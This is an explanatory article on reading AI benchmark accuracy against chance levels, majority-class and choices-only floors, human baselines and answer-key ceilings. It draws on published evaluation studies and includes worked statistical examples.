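# Using human and random-chance baselines to interpret AI benchmark accuracy

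## What floor and human scores add to an accuracy figure

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI models. The answer key lists the answers counted as correct, and accuracy is the percentage of items on which a model's answer matches the key. A model that matches the key on 310 of 500 items has an accuracy of 62%. Some benchmarks give the model a list of options to choose from. Others require it to write its own answer, which a program or a second AI model then checks against the key.

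Terminology varies between documents. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) notes that some people call an item a sample or an example, and it uses "evaluation" for what many others call a benchmark.

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), a study of benchmark quality, points out that most benchmarks give only a relative signal. Accuracy figures rank the models, but the top model may still be bad at the task, and the bottom one may be better at it than most people. To judge how good a model is, a reader needs reference points other than 0% and 100%. A model with no skill will usually score well above 0% on a multiple-choice test, and a perfect solver may score below 100% if the answer key contains mistakes.

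### The reference points, from the bottom up

The chance level is the average score a model would get by picking answers at random. It is 50% with two options per item and 25% with four. It is harder to calculate only when items differ in their number of options or allow several right answers.

A test-taker can sometimes beat random guessing without the skill that a test is meant to measure. The floor is the highest score reachable without that skill, and it is at or above the chance level. If "yes" is the right answer to 58% of the items on a yes/no test, a program that always answers "yes" scores 58% without reading anything. Other programs do well by using only part of each item, for instance by picking the longest option without seeing the question. To judge whether a score is evidence of the skill, readers need to compare it with the floor, and the chance level is only a first estimate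 of the floor.

A human baseline is a score for people on the same benchmark. It depends on who those people are, the conditions they work under, and how their answers are combined. On a medical test, the average score of a hundred hurried online workers and the score from a majority vote of five physicians with open textbooks are both human baselines, but they could differ by forty points. A human baseline helps readers interpret an unfamiliar percentage by relating it to the performance of people whose abilities they have some sense of.

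The ceiling is the score a perfect solver could expect. If 4% of the answers in the key are wrong, a solver who answers every question correctly will score 96%. The gap between a model's score and the ceiling is its headroom, which is how much more improvement the benchmark could measure. People often score below the ceiling because they get tired, misread questions or lack knowledge, so a model can beat the human score and still have room to improve.

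A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the ceiling that it no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) leave human scores out of their definition of saturation because models that have all passed the human score may still differ measurably from one another. They measured saturation on 60 text benchmarks. For each one, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the standard error of that gap, which is roughly the gap that luck in the choice of items would produce. Their index is exp(−*R*²), where *R* is this ratio, and it approaches 1 as the top five models become indistinguishable. 29 of the 60 benchmarks scored 0.7 or more, which they class as high or very high saturation.

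The figure of 29 depends heavily on one choice in the formula. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of items with its square root, so that 10,000 items count as 100. For a benchmark of that size where the best model scores 92% and the fifth scores 91%, their index is about 0.94, in the "very high" band. With the full item count, it would be below 0.01, in the "very low" band. When they used full item counts as a sensitivity check, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, although most of the others moved only to a neighbouring band and the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92). The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the count. The index also uses the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so a benchmark would look saturated if its top five models were all stuck at 30%. Akhtar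 and colleagues call this stagnation, and they concede that it is hard to tell apart from saturation without a reliable estimate of the ceiling.

### One score on three tests

Suppose a model scores 62% on each of three tests. The first has two options per question, and ordinary people score 97% on it. The second has four options per question, and experts in the subject score 65%. The third requires a free-form answer, and no one has measured how well people do on it.

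| Test | Chance level | Human baseline | 62% against chance | 62% against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 50% | 97% (ordinary people) | 12 points above | 35 points below |
| Four options | 25% | 65% (experts) | 37 points above | 3 points below |
| Free answer | close to 0% | none | about 62 points above | unknown |

The model does badly on the two-option test. It would score 62% on average if it knew the answers to 24% of the items and guessed the rest at random. (That 24% is in effect its chance-corrected score, which is rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1.) People get 3 items in 100 wrong and the model gets 38 wrong, so it lacks something that almost everyone has. If the answer key leans towards "yes", as in the earlier example, the floor rises to 58%, and the model is only four points better than a program that ignores the questions.

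The four-option result is much more impressive. The same arithmetic, with a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly, puts the share of answers the model knew at about 49%, and its score is within three points of that of people who know the field. Whether the model is really behind them depends on how many experts took the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, includes an example report in which 15 imaginary experts average 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. A three-point gap would fall well within an interval that wide. The experts may have scored only 65% because the items are hard or because the answer key contains errors. If the key contains errors, the model's 62% could be closer to the highest achievable score than it looks.

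The free-answer test has the highest score in the table, 62%, but a reader can conclude less from it than its size suggests. Guessing gets almost nothing when the answer could be any word or number, so 62% is decent evidence that the model can do something, unless the same few answers keep recurring in the key. Without a human score, though, a reader can't tell whether 62% is far below what most adults would get or better than any living specialist could do. McCaslin and colleagues make the same complaint about a 60% score reported alone on a dangerous-capability benchmark, because readers can't tell what it means for real-world risk.

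### What benchmark guidelines ask for

Guidelines ask for human performance because of cases like the free-answer test. *BetterBench* explains the reasoning most explicitly. It draws 46 criteria from the literature and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers, and applies them to 24 benchmarks. A benchmark earns 0, 5, 10 or 15 points on each criterion, and an average of 10 is reasonably good. Three of the 14 design criteria concern reference points. *BetterBench* argues that a human score puts a model's performance into perspective, and that a random score shows how much of that performance might come from luck or from the design of the test. Floors and ceilings show whether progress remains to be made and when to retire the benchmark.

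| Points | Floors and ceilings | Human performance | Random performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Absent | Absent, with no explanation | Absent, with no explanation |
| 5 | Visible in a figure only | Mentioned in passing, no measurement | Mentioned, no number |
| 10 | Given for some metrics | Given, but not how the authors obtained it | Given for some tasks |
| 15 | Given for all metrics | Given, with how the authors obtained it | Given for all tasks |

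This criterion does not apply to benchmarks for which a human or random score is impossible. In the table, "floors and ceilings" seems to mean the lowest and highest possible scores, since *BetterBench* gives 0 and 15 when it applies the checklist to itself. Those limits are much easier to report than the score reachable without skill, or the score a perfect solver would get against an answer key with errors.

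The points also depend on disclosure rather than quality, so a team that tested only three colleagues and said so would get the full 15 for human performance. A benchmark's overall mark doesn't show whether it has a usable baseline either, since the average also covers such things as code comments and the licence. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam across academic and professional subjects, came last with 5.5, while GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, got 11.0, but neither figure measures how well people do on the test. Fourteen of the 24 benchmarks came with neither repeated runs of the same model nor any measure of statistical uncertainty, which matters more to anyone comparing a score with a floor.

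Later guidance asks for more detail about the people tested. Under McCaslin and colleagues' standard, a developer who reports a human baseline must at minimum give the number of participants, their qualifications, their scores, the time they had and the resources they could use. For full credit, the developer must also report, among other things, how it recruited and motivated the participants, the uncertainty in their scores, and any difference between the test they took and the one the model took. Time and motivation matter because people who had little of either will score low, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

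McCaslin and colleagues allow a developer to omit a human baseline if testing people would be illegal, unsafe or too expensive, or if models already far outscore experts. The developer must then explain the omission and supply some other comparison. One option is a stronger model's score on the same test. This is easy to obtain, but they warn that if each new model only has to look unremarkable beside the last, scores can rise to an alarming level without anyone remarking on it. Another option is a panel of experts who agree on thresholds. In their example, the panel treats 45% to 65% as moderately concerning and anything higher as highly concerning. If such a panel had chosen the same bands for the free-answer test above, the model's 62% could be read as moderately concerning, but that rating would rest on the experts' judgement about the test, not on a measurement of anyone's ability.

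The 2026 guidance is looser. The International Network calls baselines such as human performance "beneficial" when the aim is to compare AI with other ways of doing a task, and says they should be statistically robust. It gives the example of a 10% score, which could be strong or poor. It does not cover how to interpret results, but the draft guidelines it builds on, which the US standards agency announced in January 2026 on the page *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, have a section on analysing and reporting them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) distils a reporting framework from 52 papers and advises piloting an evaluation and calibrating its baselines before using it.

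Chance levels get less attention in these newer documents than they did in 2024. McCaslin and colleagues' checklist has no line for them, and none of the Network's recommendations concerns them. Perhaps both groups assume that readers can work out the chance level from the number of options. Readers often can, but the floor depends on how the right answers are distributed and on what clues the options give away, which readers cannot determine without the items and the answer key.

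Current practice falls short of this advice. *Evaluation Cards* reports that scores were always present across 635 benchmarks, but the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation the paper looked for. That figure probably overstates how much is missing, because the software found a matching description for only 211 of the benchmarks. It also covers documentation of every kind, not only baselines. *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* reviewed 115 human baselines against a checklist and judged existing methods neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support the claims of "super-human" performance often based on them.

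### The order of work

The floor comes first because every later step depends on it and because calculating it requires only the items, the answer key and a few simple programs. The next step is to test whether the model's score exceeds the floor by more than luck would explain. If it does not, there is little point in going further, because a score that a shortcut could produce is no evidence of skill, whatever people score on the same items.

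Obtaining a human score costs much more. In McCaslin and colleagues' hypothetical example, 15 experts earn $200 an hour for up to eight hours, or up to $24,000 in total before bonuses. Their answers can also help find mistakes in the answer key, because the natural items to check are those where careful experts agree with each other but disagree with the key. The estimate of the ceiling therefore comes after the human score.

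To compare the model with people, we first need to know the test's ceiling. On the four-option test, the model scored 62% and the experts 65%. If the ceiling is 67%, both have nearly mastered whatever the test can measure. If it is 99%, they are about equally far from mastering it and may be failing on quite different items. A conclusion about what the model can do, or whether it is safe to release, requires all of these figures and an argument that the test items resemble the work the conclusion is about.

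## Working out what a model can score without the skill

To find the floor, which is the score a model can get without the skill, an evaluator tries several guessing strategies on the benchmark, each using more information than the last, and takes the highest score. The simplest strategy uses only the number of options in each item. The next also uses the most common answer in the key, and a third adds part of each item, usually the options without the question.

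### The chance level

A random guess at an item with *k* options is right with probability 1/*k*. When items differ in their number of options, the chance level is the mean of 1/*k* over all the items. Dividing 1 by the average number of options gives a figure that is too low. If half the items have two options and half have five, the chance level is the mean of 1/2 and 1/5, which is 35%, but 1/3.5 is only about 29%.

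*Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* (Gabay, Maoz and colleagues, 2025) reports a chance level of 28% for multiple-choice questions from exams set at Tel Aviv University between 2001 and 2018. This is the average chance of guessing each question correctly. GPT-4o scored 56.7% and Claude 3.5 scored 61.5%, both well above chance. Two much smaller models, Mathstral 7B and LLaMA 3 8B, scored 21.9% and 31.0%, which was not significantly better than guessing. Assuming four options for every question would put chance at 25%, and LLaMA six points above it instead of three. The average should cover only the questions the model answered, so an evaluator who tests on a sample needs to recalculate it.

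Items that ask for every correct option are much harder to guess. With *k* options there are 2ᵏ − 1 ways to tick at least one, so if only the exact set earns credit, the chance level is 1 in 15 (6.7%) for four options and 1 in 31 (3.2%) for five. Guessing is easier if the item says how many options are correct. For example, "choose two of five" allows ten pairs, so the chance level is 10%. Partial credit also raises the chance level. If each option earns a mark when the model rightly ticks it or rightly leaves it blank, coin-flipping scores 50% on average, and ticking nothing scores 70% when only 30% of the options are correct.

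*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tests a stricter format, in which the model sees one option at a time and must accept the right one and reject all the others. A guesser who flips a coin for each option passes a four-option item 6.25% of the time (1 in 16). A guesser who knows that one option in four is right can do better by accepting each option with probability 1/4, which succeeds about 10.5% of the time (1/4 × (3/4)³). The chance baseline therefore depends on what the guesser knows about the format, and an evaluator should assume that a model knows the format well.

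On free-response questions, random guessing scores close to zero, but a model without the skill may score higher. If the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. But if 5% of the correct answers are 2, a program that always answers "2" scores 5%. A lenient grader can also raise the score by accepting some answers that are wrong or too vague to be judged right or wrong. One way to measure this is to give the grader answers that belong to other questions and count how many it accepts.

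### Extra tries

A model allowed two different guesses at a four-option item will be right half the time without knowing anything. In general, *t* different guesses at *k* options succeed with probability *t*/*k*. If the guesses are independent, so that one may repeat another, the probability is 1 − (1 − 1/*k*)ᵗ, which is 44% for two guesses at four options. Evaluators often run a model several times on each item, and the chance level then depends on how they combine the runs.

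| Scoring rule for five attempts at a four-option item | Chance level |
|---|---|
| Average over the attempts | 25% |
| Right at least once, independent guesses | 76% |
| Right at least three times, independent guesses | 10% |
| Right at least three times, same guess every time | 25% |

Gabay and colleagues asked each question five times and reported both the average accuracy and the share of questions that a model got right at least three times. They compared both figures with the same 28% baseline. For the second figure, that baseline is too high if a model's guesses vary from run to run, but about right if the model repeats its answers, as Claude 3.5 mostly did.

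### Metrics other than accuracy

Many benchmarks report a metric other than accuracy, and each metric has its own chance level. For example, *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit in which AI judges look for flaws in multiple-choice items. The paper checks the judges against people's labels and, for comparison, scores three guessers that never look at the item. It uses three metrics. Accuracy is the share of labels that match. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that really are flawed) and recall (the share of flawed items that get flagged). Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, given how often each side uses each label.

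| Guesser or judge | Accuracy | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Does the item appear online?** | | | |
| Coin-flip | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Always "flawed" | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Always "not flawed" | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5 with Google search | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| **Does an exam item break a writing rule?** | | | |
| Coin-flip | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Always "flawed" | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
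| Always "not flawed" | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

On the first task, the best judge has a lower F1 than a program that labels every item flawed. If a share *p* of the items is flawed, that program has a precision of *p* and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2*p*/(1 + *p*), which is 0.70 when *p* is 0.54. On the second task, a program that never finds a fault has an accuracy of 93%, so a model can reach that score without any skill. Kappa is the easiest of the three metrics to interpret because it is the only one that gives all three guessers zero. An evaluator who reports accuracy or F1 should run the constant guessers through the same scoring code and report their results next to the model's.

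### Always giving the commonest answer

A guesser who picks uniformly at random from *k* answers has an expected score of 1/*k*, however unevenly the answers are distributed in the key. If answer *a* makes up a share *p*ₐ of the key and the guesser gives it with probability *q*ₐ, the expected score is the sum of *p*ₐ*q*ₐ over all the answers. When every *q*ₐ is 1/*k*, the sum is 1/*k* because the shares add up to 1. Always giving the most common answer maximizes the sum, which then equals that answer's share of the key. This score is the majority-class baseline, and it can be well above the chance level.

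WNLI, one of nine tasks in the 2018 language-understanding benchmark GLUE, shows what happens when readers overlook the score a model can get without the skill. Each item has two sentences. The second replaces an ambiguous pronoun in the first with something it might refer to, and the test-taker decides whether the second sentence follows from the first. There are two possible answers, so the chance level is 50%. In 2019 BERT, then one of the leading language models, scored 65.1%, which looks like a partial success because it is fifteen points above chance.

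A score of 65.1% on WNLI is no evidence of skill, because always giving the most common answer scores the same. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) noted that no system on the GLUE leaderboard had beaten this majority-class baseline. In the paper's own tests, BERT, BigBird (a newer model), and a version of BERT trained on no more than 500 examples all scored exactly 65.1%, which would be a strange coincidence if they were judging each item individually. BERT's score fell to 59.3% on the items where five human annotators all agreed. The score of a program that always gives the same answer shifts in this way too, because it equals the share of items with that answer.

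People scored 95.9% on WNLI, by majority vote among five crowdworkers. This makes it very hard to maintain that the task is broken, because people could hardly agree with a broken answer key that often. Several papers had given that explanation for their models' poor results, and the BERT paper left WNLI out as "problematic". The suspicion was reasonable when only model scores were available.

Deciding which answer is most common is slightly difficult. An evaluator who can't see the test key has to use the training items, which may have a different mix of answers. An evaluator who can see the key will slightly overstate the floor on a small test, because some answer always comes out ahead by luck. If the key to 100 four-option items is drawn at random, the most common letter will be right for about 30 of them, although random guessing would get about 25.

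### Models that favour "yes" or one letter

Benchmark designers can balance the answer key so that giving the same answer to every question scores no higher than chance. Models can still answer this way, and the overall score may not show it.

Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on yes/no questions about words such as "probably" and "might". One item states that Savir is probably going to be at the party and asks whether it is true that Savir might be there. Each inference appears in an affirmative and a negated form, so "yes" and "no" are right about equally often. Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, scored 54.8%. It answered "yes" to almost every question, so it was right on about 94% of the items where the answer was "yes" and on fewer than 10% of those where it was "no".

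To expose this, Hasan and colleagues report the lower of those two figures. A program that always gives the same answer scores 0%, and one that flips a coin scores 50%. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 50%. The researchers call this measure a "competence floor", but it describes a model's answers rather than the test, so it differs from a benchmark's floor.

Ambiguous wording lowers some models' results. A model may take "Is it not correct that…?" as an invitation to agree, and answer "yes" to mean "yes, it is correct". Claude Opus 4.7 got 78% of negated questions right when they used "incorrect" or "invalid", but 21% when they used "not correct" or "not valid". It scores 57% on its worse half over the whole benchmark, but 87% on affirmative questions alone. Leaving out the negated questions hardly changes how many models exceed 50% on their worse half. Only ten of the 29 do, and Qwen3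 0.6B gets 3%. Hasan and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, so the results may not carry over to models that reason before they answer.

Failure to answer can distort the comparison with chance in the other direction. DeepSeek-R1 7B gave neither a "yes" nor a "no" to 61.5% of these questions and scored 20.2%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. A random guesser always answers, so a score below chance may mean only that the model often failed to answer. Some researchers give unusable answers the credit that a random guess would earn, which is 0.25 on a four-option item. Either this policy or marking unusable answers wrong is defensible if the evaluator states which was used and reports how many answers were unusable.

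On multiple-choice tests, the equivalent habit is favouring one letter. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance*, examined MMLU, where the right answer is D for about 27% of items and A for about 23%. They counted the letter each model gave the highest probability as its answer. GPT-2 chose A almost every time and scored 23.1%, almost exactly the share of items where A is correct.

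They then made four new versions of MMLU by moving the options around so that the right answer was never A in the first version, never B in the second, and so on. A model's result is its lowest score on the four. Random guessing still scores 25%, but always choosing the same letter scores 0. GPT-2 scored 0.7% on the version where A is never right and about 33% on the other three. Mistral 7B, a stronger model, scored 39.3% on the original test and 27.3% on the version where A is never right, so a large part of its apparent margin over chance came from questions where the letter it favoured happened to be right. LLaMA 3 fell only from 57.4% to 56.0%. All these models were small and are now old, and they answered without worked examples, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems. The method needs only four runs, though, and works on any test with lettered options.

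### Hiding the question

A partial-input baseline is the score a model gets when it sees only part of each item. On multiple-choice tests, this usually means showing the model the options but not the question, which researchers call a "choices-only" test. If the wrong options are shorter or sillier than the right one, or written in a different style, a model can do well without seeing the question.

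Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tested four open models (LLaMA-2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-2) on multiple-choice items with the questions removed. They used three benchmarks: MMLU; ARC, which consists of school science questions; and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short passage. The models saw between 5 and 25 solved examples, also without questions. They scored significantly above the majority-class baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest gain was 33 percentage points, for LLaMA-2 on HellaSwag, where it scored 58.5% without seeing the passage.

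Balepur and colleagues tested three possible sources of these points. They found little sign that the models had memorised the answers. They next asked the models to judge each option alone. On ARC and MMLU this worked less well than showing all the options together, so part of the clue must lie in how the options relate to each other. For example, one even number stands out among three odd ones. Lastly, they had each model guess the missing question and then answer its own guess. In 42% of the 43 ARC items where LLaMA-2 reached the right answer this way with an answerable question, the guessed question meant the same as the real one.

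People wrote HellaSwag's right endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so the two differ in style. The same team trained T5, an older and less knowledgeable model, on the options alone. It scored 72.1% on HellaSwag but barely beat the majority-class baseline on ARC. This suggests that a model can learn to spot HellaSwag's clues from the wording alone, while using ARC's clues takes some knowledge of the world.

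### Do models use these clues when they can see the question?

A model that can answer without the question may still read the question when it has one. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested this with pairs of questions that share two options but have opposite answers. If the options are "the sun" and "the rain", the answer to one question is "the sun" and the answer to the other is "the rain". A program that looks only at the options can't tell the two questions apart, so it can do no better than chance. They assembled 820 such questions by searching six existing collections of commonsense and science questions for right answers that could serve as each other's wrong options.

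Balepur and Rudinger then ranked 12 models on the original questions and on the pairs. A model that ranked high because it used clues in the options should have fallen in the ranking on the pairs, but none fell much. The two rankings agreed closely, with a Kendall's tau of 0.88 or 0.91 depending on the number of solved examples in the prompt (1 would mean identical order). They conclude that the models do not rely on shortcuts based only on the options when they can see the question.

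The evidence shows only that no model gained much more from the clues than the others. If all 12 models had gained ten points from them, the ranking would have been the same. The pairs have two options and the original items have up to eight, so comparing the scores can't show how large a shared gain might be. The study supports using the benchmark to rank models, but someone who wants to know whether a score of 60% reflects knowledge still needs the floor.

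### Choices-only scores since 2025

Newer models also do well without seeing the question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 models on 1,000 items from each of ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. Every model beat random guessing when given only the answer options, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Letting the models reason step by step before answering raised their options-only scores in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 25 of 36 when they could see the question, and longer reasoning added little.

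The models' written reasoning gives some idea of how they choose an answer without seeing the question. The team sorted 180 examples from ARC by strategy. Some strategies were shallow, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the model recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements or tried to reconstruct the question. When it tried to reconstruct the question, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if its answer was right and 9% of the time if its answer was wrong. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, but this reasoning passed three checks, and the team treats it as soft evidence. In one check, GPT-5 used the reasoning to identify the model's chosen option correctly more than 90% of the time.

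Setting a floor is difficult because a model that works out from four options that the question must be about recycling, and then answers correctly, has used much of the knowledge the test was meant to measure. *BenchMarker*, an audit by Balepur and colleagues, tries to separate such cases from real shortcuts. It counts an item as having a shortcut only if models can answer it from the options alone and their guess at the question is wrong. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, models could answer 83% of the items without the question, but only 6% had a shortcut. On HellaSwag, 31% of the items had one.

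I would not replace 83% with 6% as the floor, however. 

The 6% is a share of items, not a guesser's score, since even a random guesser would get some of the other 94% right. It also depends on an AI judge's decisions about whether two questions match, which agreed with people's labels 82% of the time. The score a model can get on TruthfulQA without the skill probably lies between the chance level and 83%, but nobody has determined it precisely.

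Training a model on the answer options alone can reveal clues that prompting misses. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B to pick the right option without the question and tested it on items it had not seen. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with ten options per item, where chance is 10%. Before this training, the same model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. MMLU-Pro added options to make guessing harder, but the trained model scored no lower on it than on MMLU. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the added options, and they seem to be easy to tell from the right answers.

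Attempts to fix a benchmark can go wrong in a similar way. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag, filtered to remove many items that models could answer from the options alone. Without the question, prompted models score lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the trained model scored higher, at 93% compared with 87%.

A subtler clue than style is how widely each option is discussed. In *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026) tested whether right answers tend to be discussed more than wrong ones. For each question, they retrieved the five Wikipedia passages closest in meaning to the options taken together, then assigned each passage to the option it most resembled. This measures how much is written about a concept rather than how often a word occurs, so "flu" and "influenza" count as the same thing. Always picking the option with the most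 passages beat random guessing by 0.9 to 9.0 percentage points on four sets of science questions.

Picking the most prevalent option is too unreliable a rule to serve as a general floor. In a broader collection of texts that included news and forum posts, the right answers were not consistently more prevalent than the wrong ones. When GPT-OSS 120B wrote new wrong options for one of the question sets, the rule scored 19.4%, below the chance level of 25%. With options written by Qwen3 80B, it scored 39.0%. The clues in the wrong options depend on who writes them, so an evaluator has to measure the floor again after any rewrite.

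### Removing the options

Removing the answer options keeps models from using them as clues. Chandak and colleagues had models write their own answers to existing multiple-choice questions, and used a second model to check whether each answer matched the key in meaning. On GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, scores dropped by over 20%, and the best model they tested scored 60%.

The drop in accuracy when answer options are removed reflects all the help the options gave, and shortcuts may account for only part of it. Options also help a test-taker who knows the subject, by showing what form the answer should take and by exposing calculation errors.

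Converting a multiple-choice benchmark to free answers also means discarding questions. Many make no sense without their options ("Which of the following is true?"), and others have several acceptable answers. After removing these, Chandak and colleagues had 126 questions left from GPQA Diamond and 493 from the MMLU-Pro questions they had examined, with a larger share from science and mathematics than before. A free-answer version is therefore a new benchmark, and its scores are not comparable with the old ones. Its floor is near zero if the checker is strict, but Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could fool the checker by giving vague answers or several at once.

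### Which floor to report

MMLU has been through enough of these studies to show how far the candidates for its floor can differ.

| Guesser | Score on MMLU | What it needs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random letter | 25% | The number of options | Too low if the key is uneven or the options give clues |
| Always D | about 27% | The key | Too low if the options give clues |
| Qwen3 4B trained on the options (Chandak and colleagues) | 39% | Spare items and a training run | May learn patterns that the tested model never uses |
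| GPT-5 Mini prompted with the options (Balepur and colleagues) | 49% | One extra run | Counts working out the question as guessing |

The model that guessed best on MMLU had not been trained on its options, but on HellaSwag the trained T5 did much better than the prompted LLaMA-2. Neither method is reliably better, so evaluators should run both if they can.

A sensible rule is to report the chance level and the majority-class baseline for every benchmark, since both are easy to compute. For a multiple-choice benchmark, the evaluator should add two choices-only runs, one with the model under test and one with the strongest model available, and take the highest of these scores as the floor. The prompt should tell the model to answer even without the question, because some models otherwise decline and score lower than they could. Training a model on the options is worthwhile when an AI wrote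 the wrong options, or when a claim depends on a margin of only a few points.

A floor that is too low gives a model credit for using clues in the options, while one that is too high discounts knowledge the model has. A model that scores 45% on MMLU is 20 points above chance but four points below what GPT-5 Mini gets without reading the questions, so the score alone does not establish that the model knows the subjects. If the same model scores only 30% when shown just the options, then seeing the question helps it a great deal, and it is probably using some of the intended knowledge. The 15-point difference does not measure how much of that knowledge it uses, because the model may also have used the question on items it could have answered from the options alone. A model that scores 85% is so far above every row of the table that the choice of floor hardly matters, and the extra runs would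 be more useful on a benchmark where it does.

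## Telling skill from guessing

A test's floor is the score a model has to beat. How much a margin above the floor means depends on the test's format and length. Ten points above the floor mean more when each item has two options than when it has ten, and on a short test luck alone can produce them. The calculations use the chance level, *c*, as the floor. If giving the same answer every time or running the model without the questions scores higher than chance, that score should replace *c*.

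### Correcting accuracy for guesses

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *K* of the items and guesses blindly at the rest. It gets every item it knows right, plus a share *c* of the others by luck, so its expected accuracy is

*a* = *K* + (1 − *K*)*c*.

Solving for *K* gives the chance-corrected score:

*K* = (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*).

The fraction divides the model's margin over chance by the largest margin possible. Accuracies of 60% with two options per item, 40% with four, and 28% with ten all give 0.20. Each is the accuracy expected from a model that can answer a fifth of the items and guesses at random on the rest.

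However, the same corrected score is stronger evidence of skill on a test with more options per question, because a random guesser's score varies less from one attempt to the next. The table shows how far each of the three scores is above chance on a 100-item test, measured in standard errors of the guesser's score.

| Options per item | Accuracy | Chance-corrected score | Standard error at chance | Margin over chance |
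|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 0.20 | 5.0 points | 2.0 standard errors |
| 4 | 40% | 0.20 | 4.3 points | 3.5 standard errors |
| 10 | 28% | 0.20 | 3.0 points | 6.0 standard errors |

Some exams make the same correction by deducting marks. Until 2016 the SAT, a US college admissions test, took off a quarter of a point for each wrong answer to a five-option question. In general, a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses 1/(*k* − 1) of a point, where *k* is the number of options. A blind guesser then scores 0 on average. If a candidate answers everything, the average mark per question is (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). A blank scores 0, which has the same effect as giving an unusable answer the credit that a random guess would earn.

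Cohen's kappa has the same form as the chance-corrected score, with the agreement expected by chance in place of *c*. *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) reports kappa on exams that mix three-option and four-option questions. It sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of options, which makes its kappa identical to the chance-corrected score. The usual definition calculates chance agreement from how often the answer key and the model use each answer, so the two results can differ for a model that favours one answer. If 58% of the answers in a yes/no key are "yes", a program that always answers "yes" has a chance-corrected score of 0.16 but a kappa of 0 under the usual definition.

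Correcting for chance never changes the ranking of models on a single test with a fixed number of options. It matters when someone averages or compares results from tests with different chance levels.

### Partial knowledge

The formula assumes that a test-taker either knows an answer or picks blindly among all the options, but often neither is true. A model that can rule out one wrong option in every four-option item, and guesses among the other three, scores 33%. Its corrected score is 0.11, although it knows none of the answers. If it can rule out two wrong options, it scores 50% and its corrected score is 0.33. A model that knows a third of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest has the same accuracy, but it would be far more useful to someone asking a question that has no listed options.

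Models can also work backwards from the options. *STEER-ME* (Raman, Lundy et al., 2025) tested 27 models on microeconomics and found that they frequently used the answer choices to find the right option instead of deriving the solution. For example, if a question asks for the price at which supply equals demand, a model can put each of the four prices into both equations and see which one fits. It could get every item right this way, for a corrected score of 1, without being able to solve the equations. Removing the options can eliminate this advantage, but correcting for guessing can't, because the model isn't guessing.

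False beliefs have the opposite effect. The formula deducts the points a model would gain from lucky guesses, but a model that is convinced of a wrong answer doesn't guess, so it never gains those points. If a model knows 40% of the answers on a four-option test, is mistaken about 30%, and guesses the remaining 30%, it scores 47.5% on average. Its corrected score is then 0.30, although it knows 0.40 of the answers.

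The chance-corrected score is a fair way to put tests with different numbers of options on one scale, but it poorly estimates how many answers a model knows.

### Could luck explain the margin?

The number of items that a random guesser gets right follows a binomial distribution. With *n* items, the probability of getting exactly *j* right is

C(*n*, *j*) *c*ʲ (1 − *c*)ⁿ⁻ʲ,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* items out of *n*. Adding up these probabilities from the model's number of right answers to *n* gives the chance that a guesser would do at least as well. The standard error of the guesser's score is √(*c*(1 − *c*)/*n*).

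GPQA Diamond has 198 items with four options each, so the standard error of a random guesser's score is √(0.25 × 0.75/198), or about 3.1 percentage points. A random guesser gets 60 or more right (30.3%) about 5% of the time, and 65 or more (32.8%) less than 1% of the time, so a score needs to reach about 30% to be distinguishable from guessing. When items differ in their number of options, the evaluator can instead simulate a few thousand random guessers and count how many do at least as well as the model.

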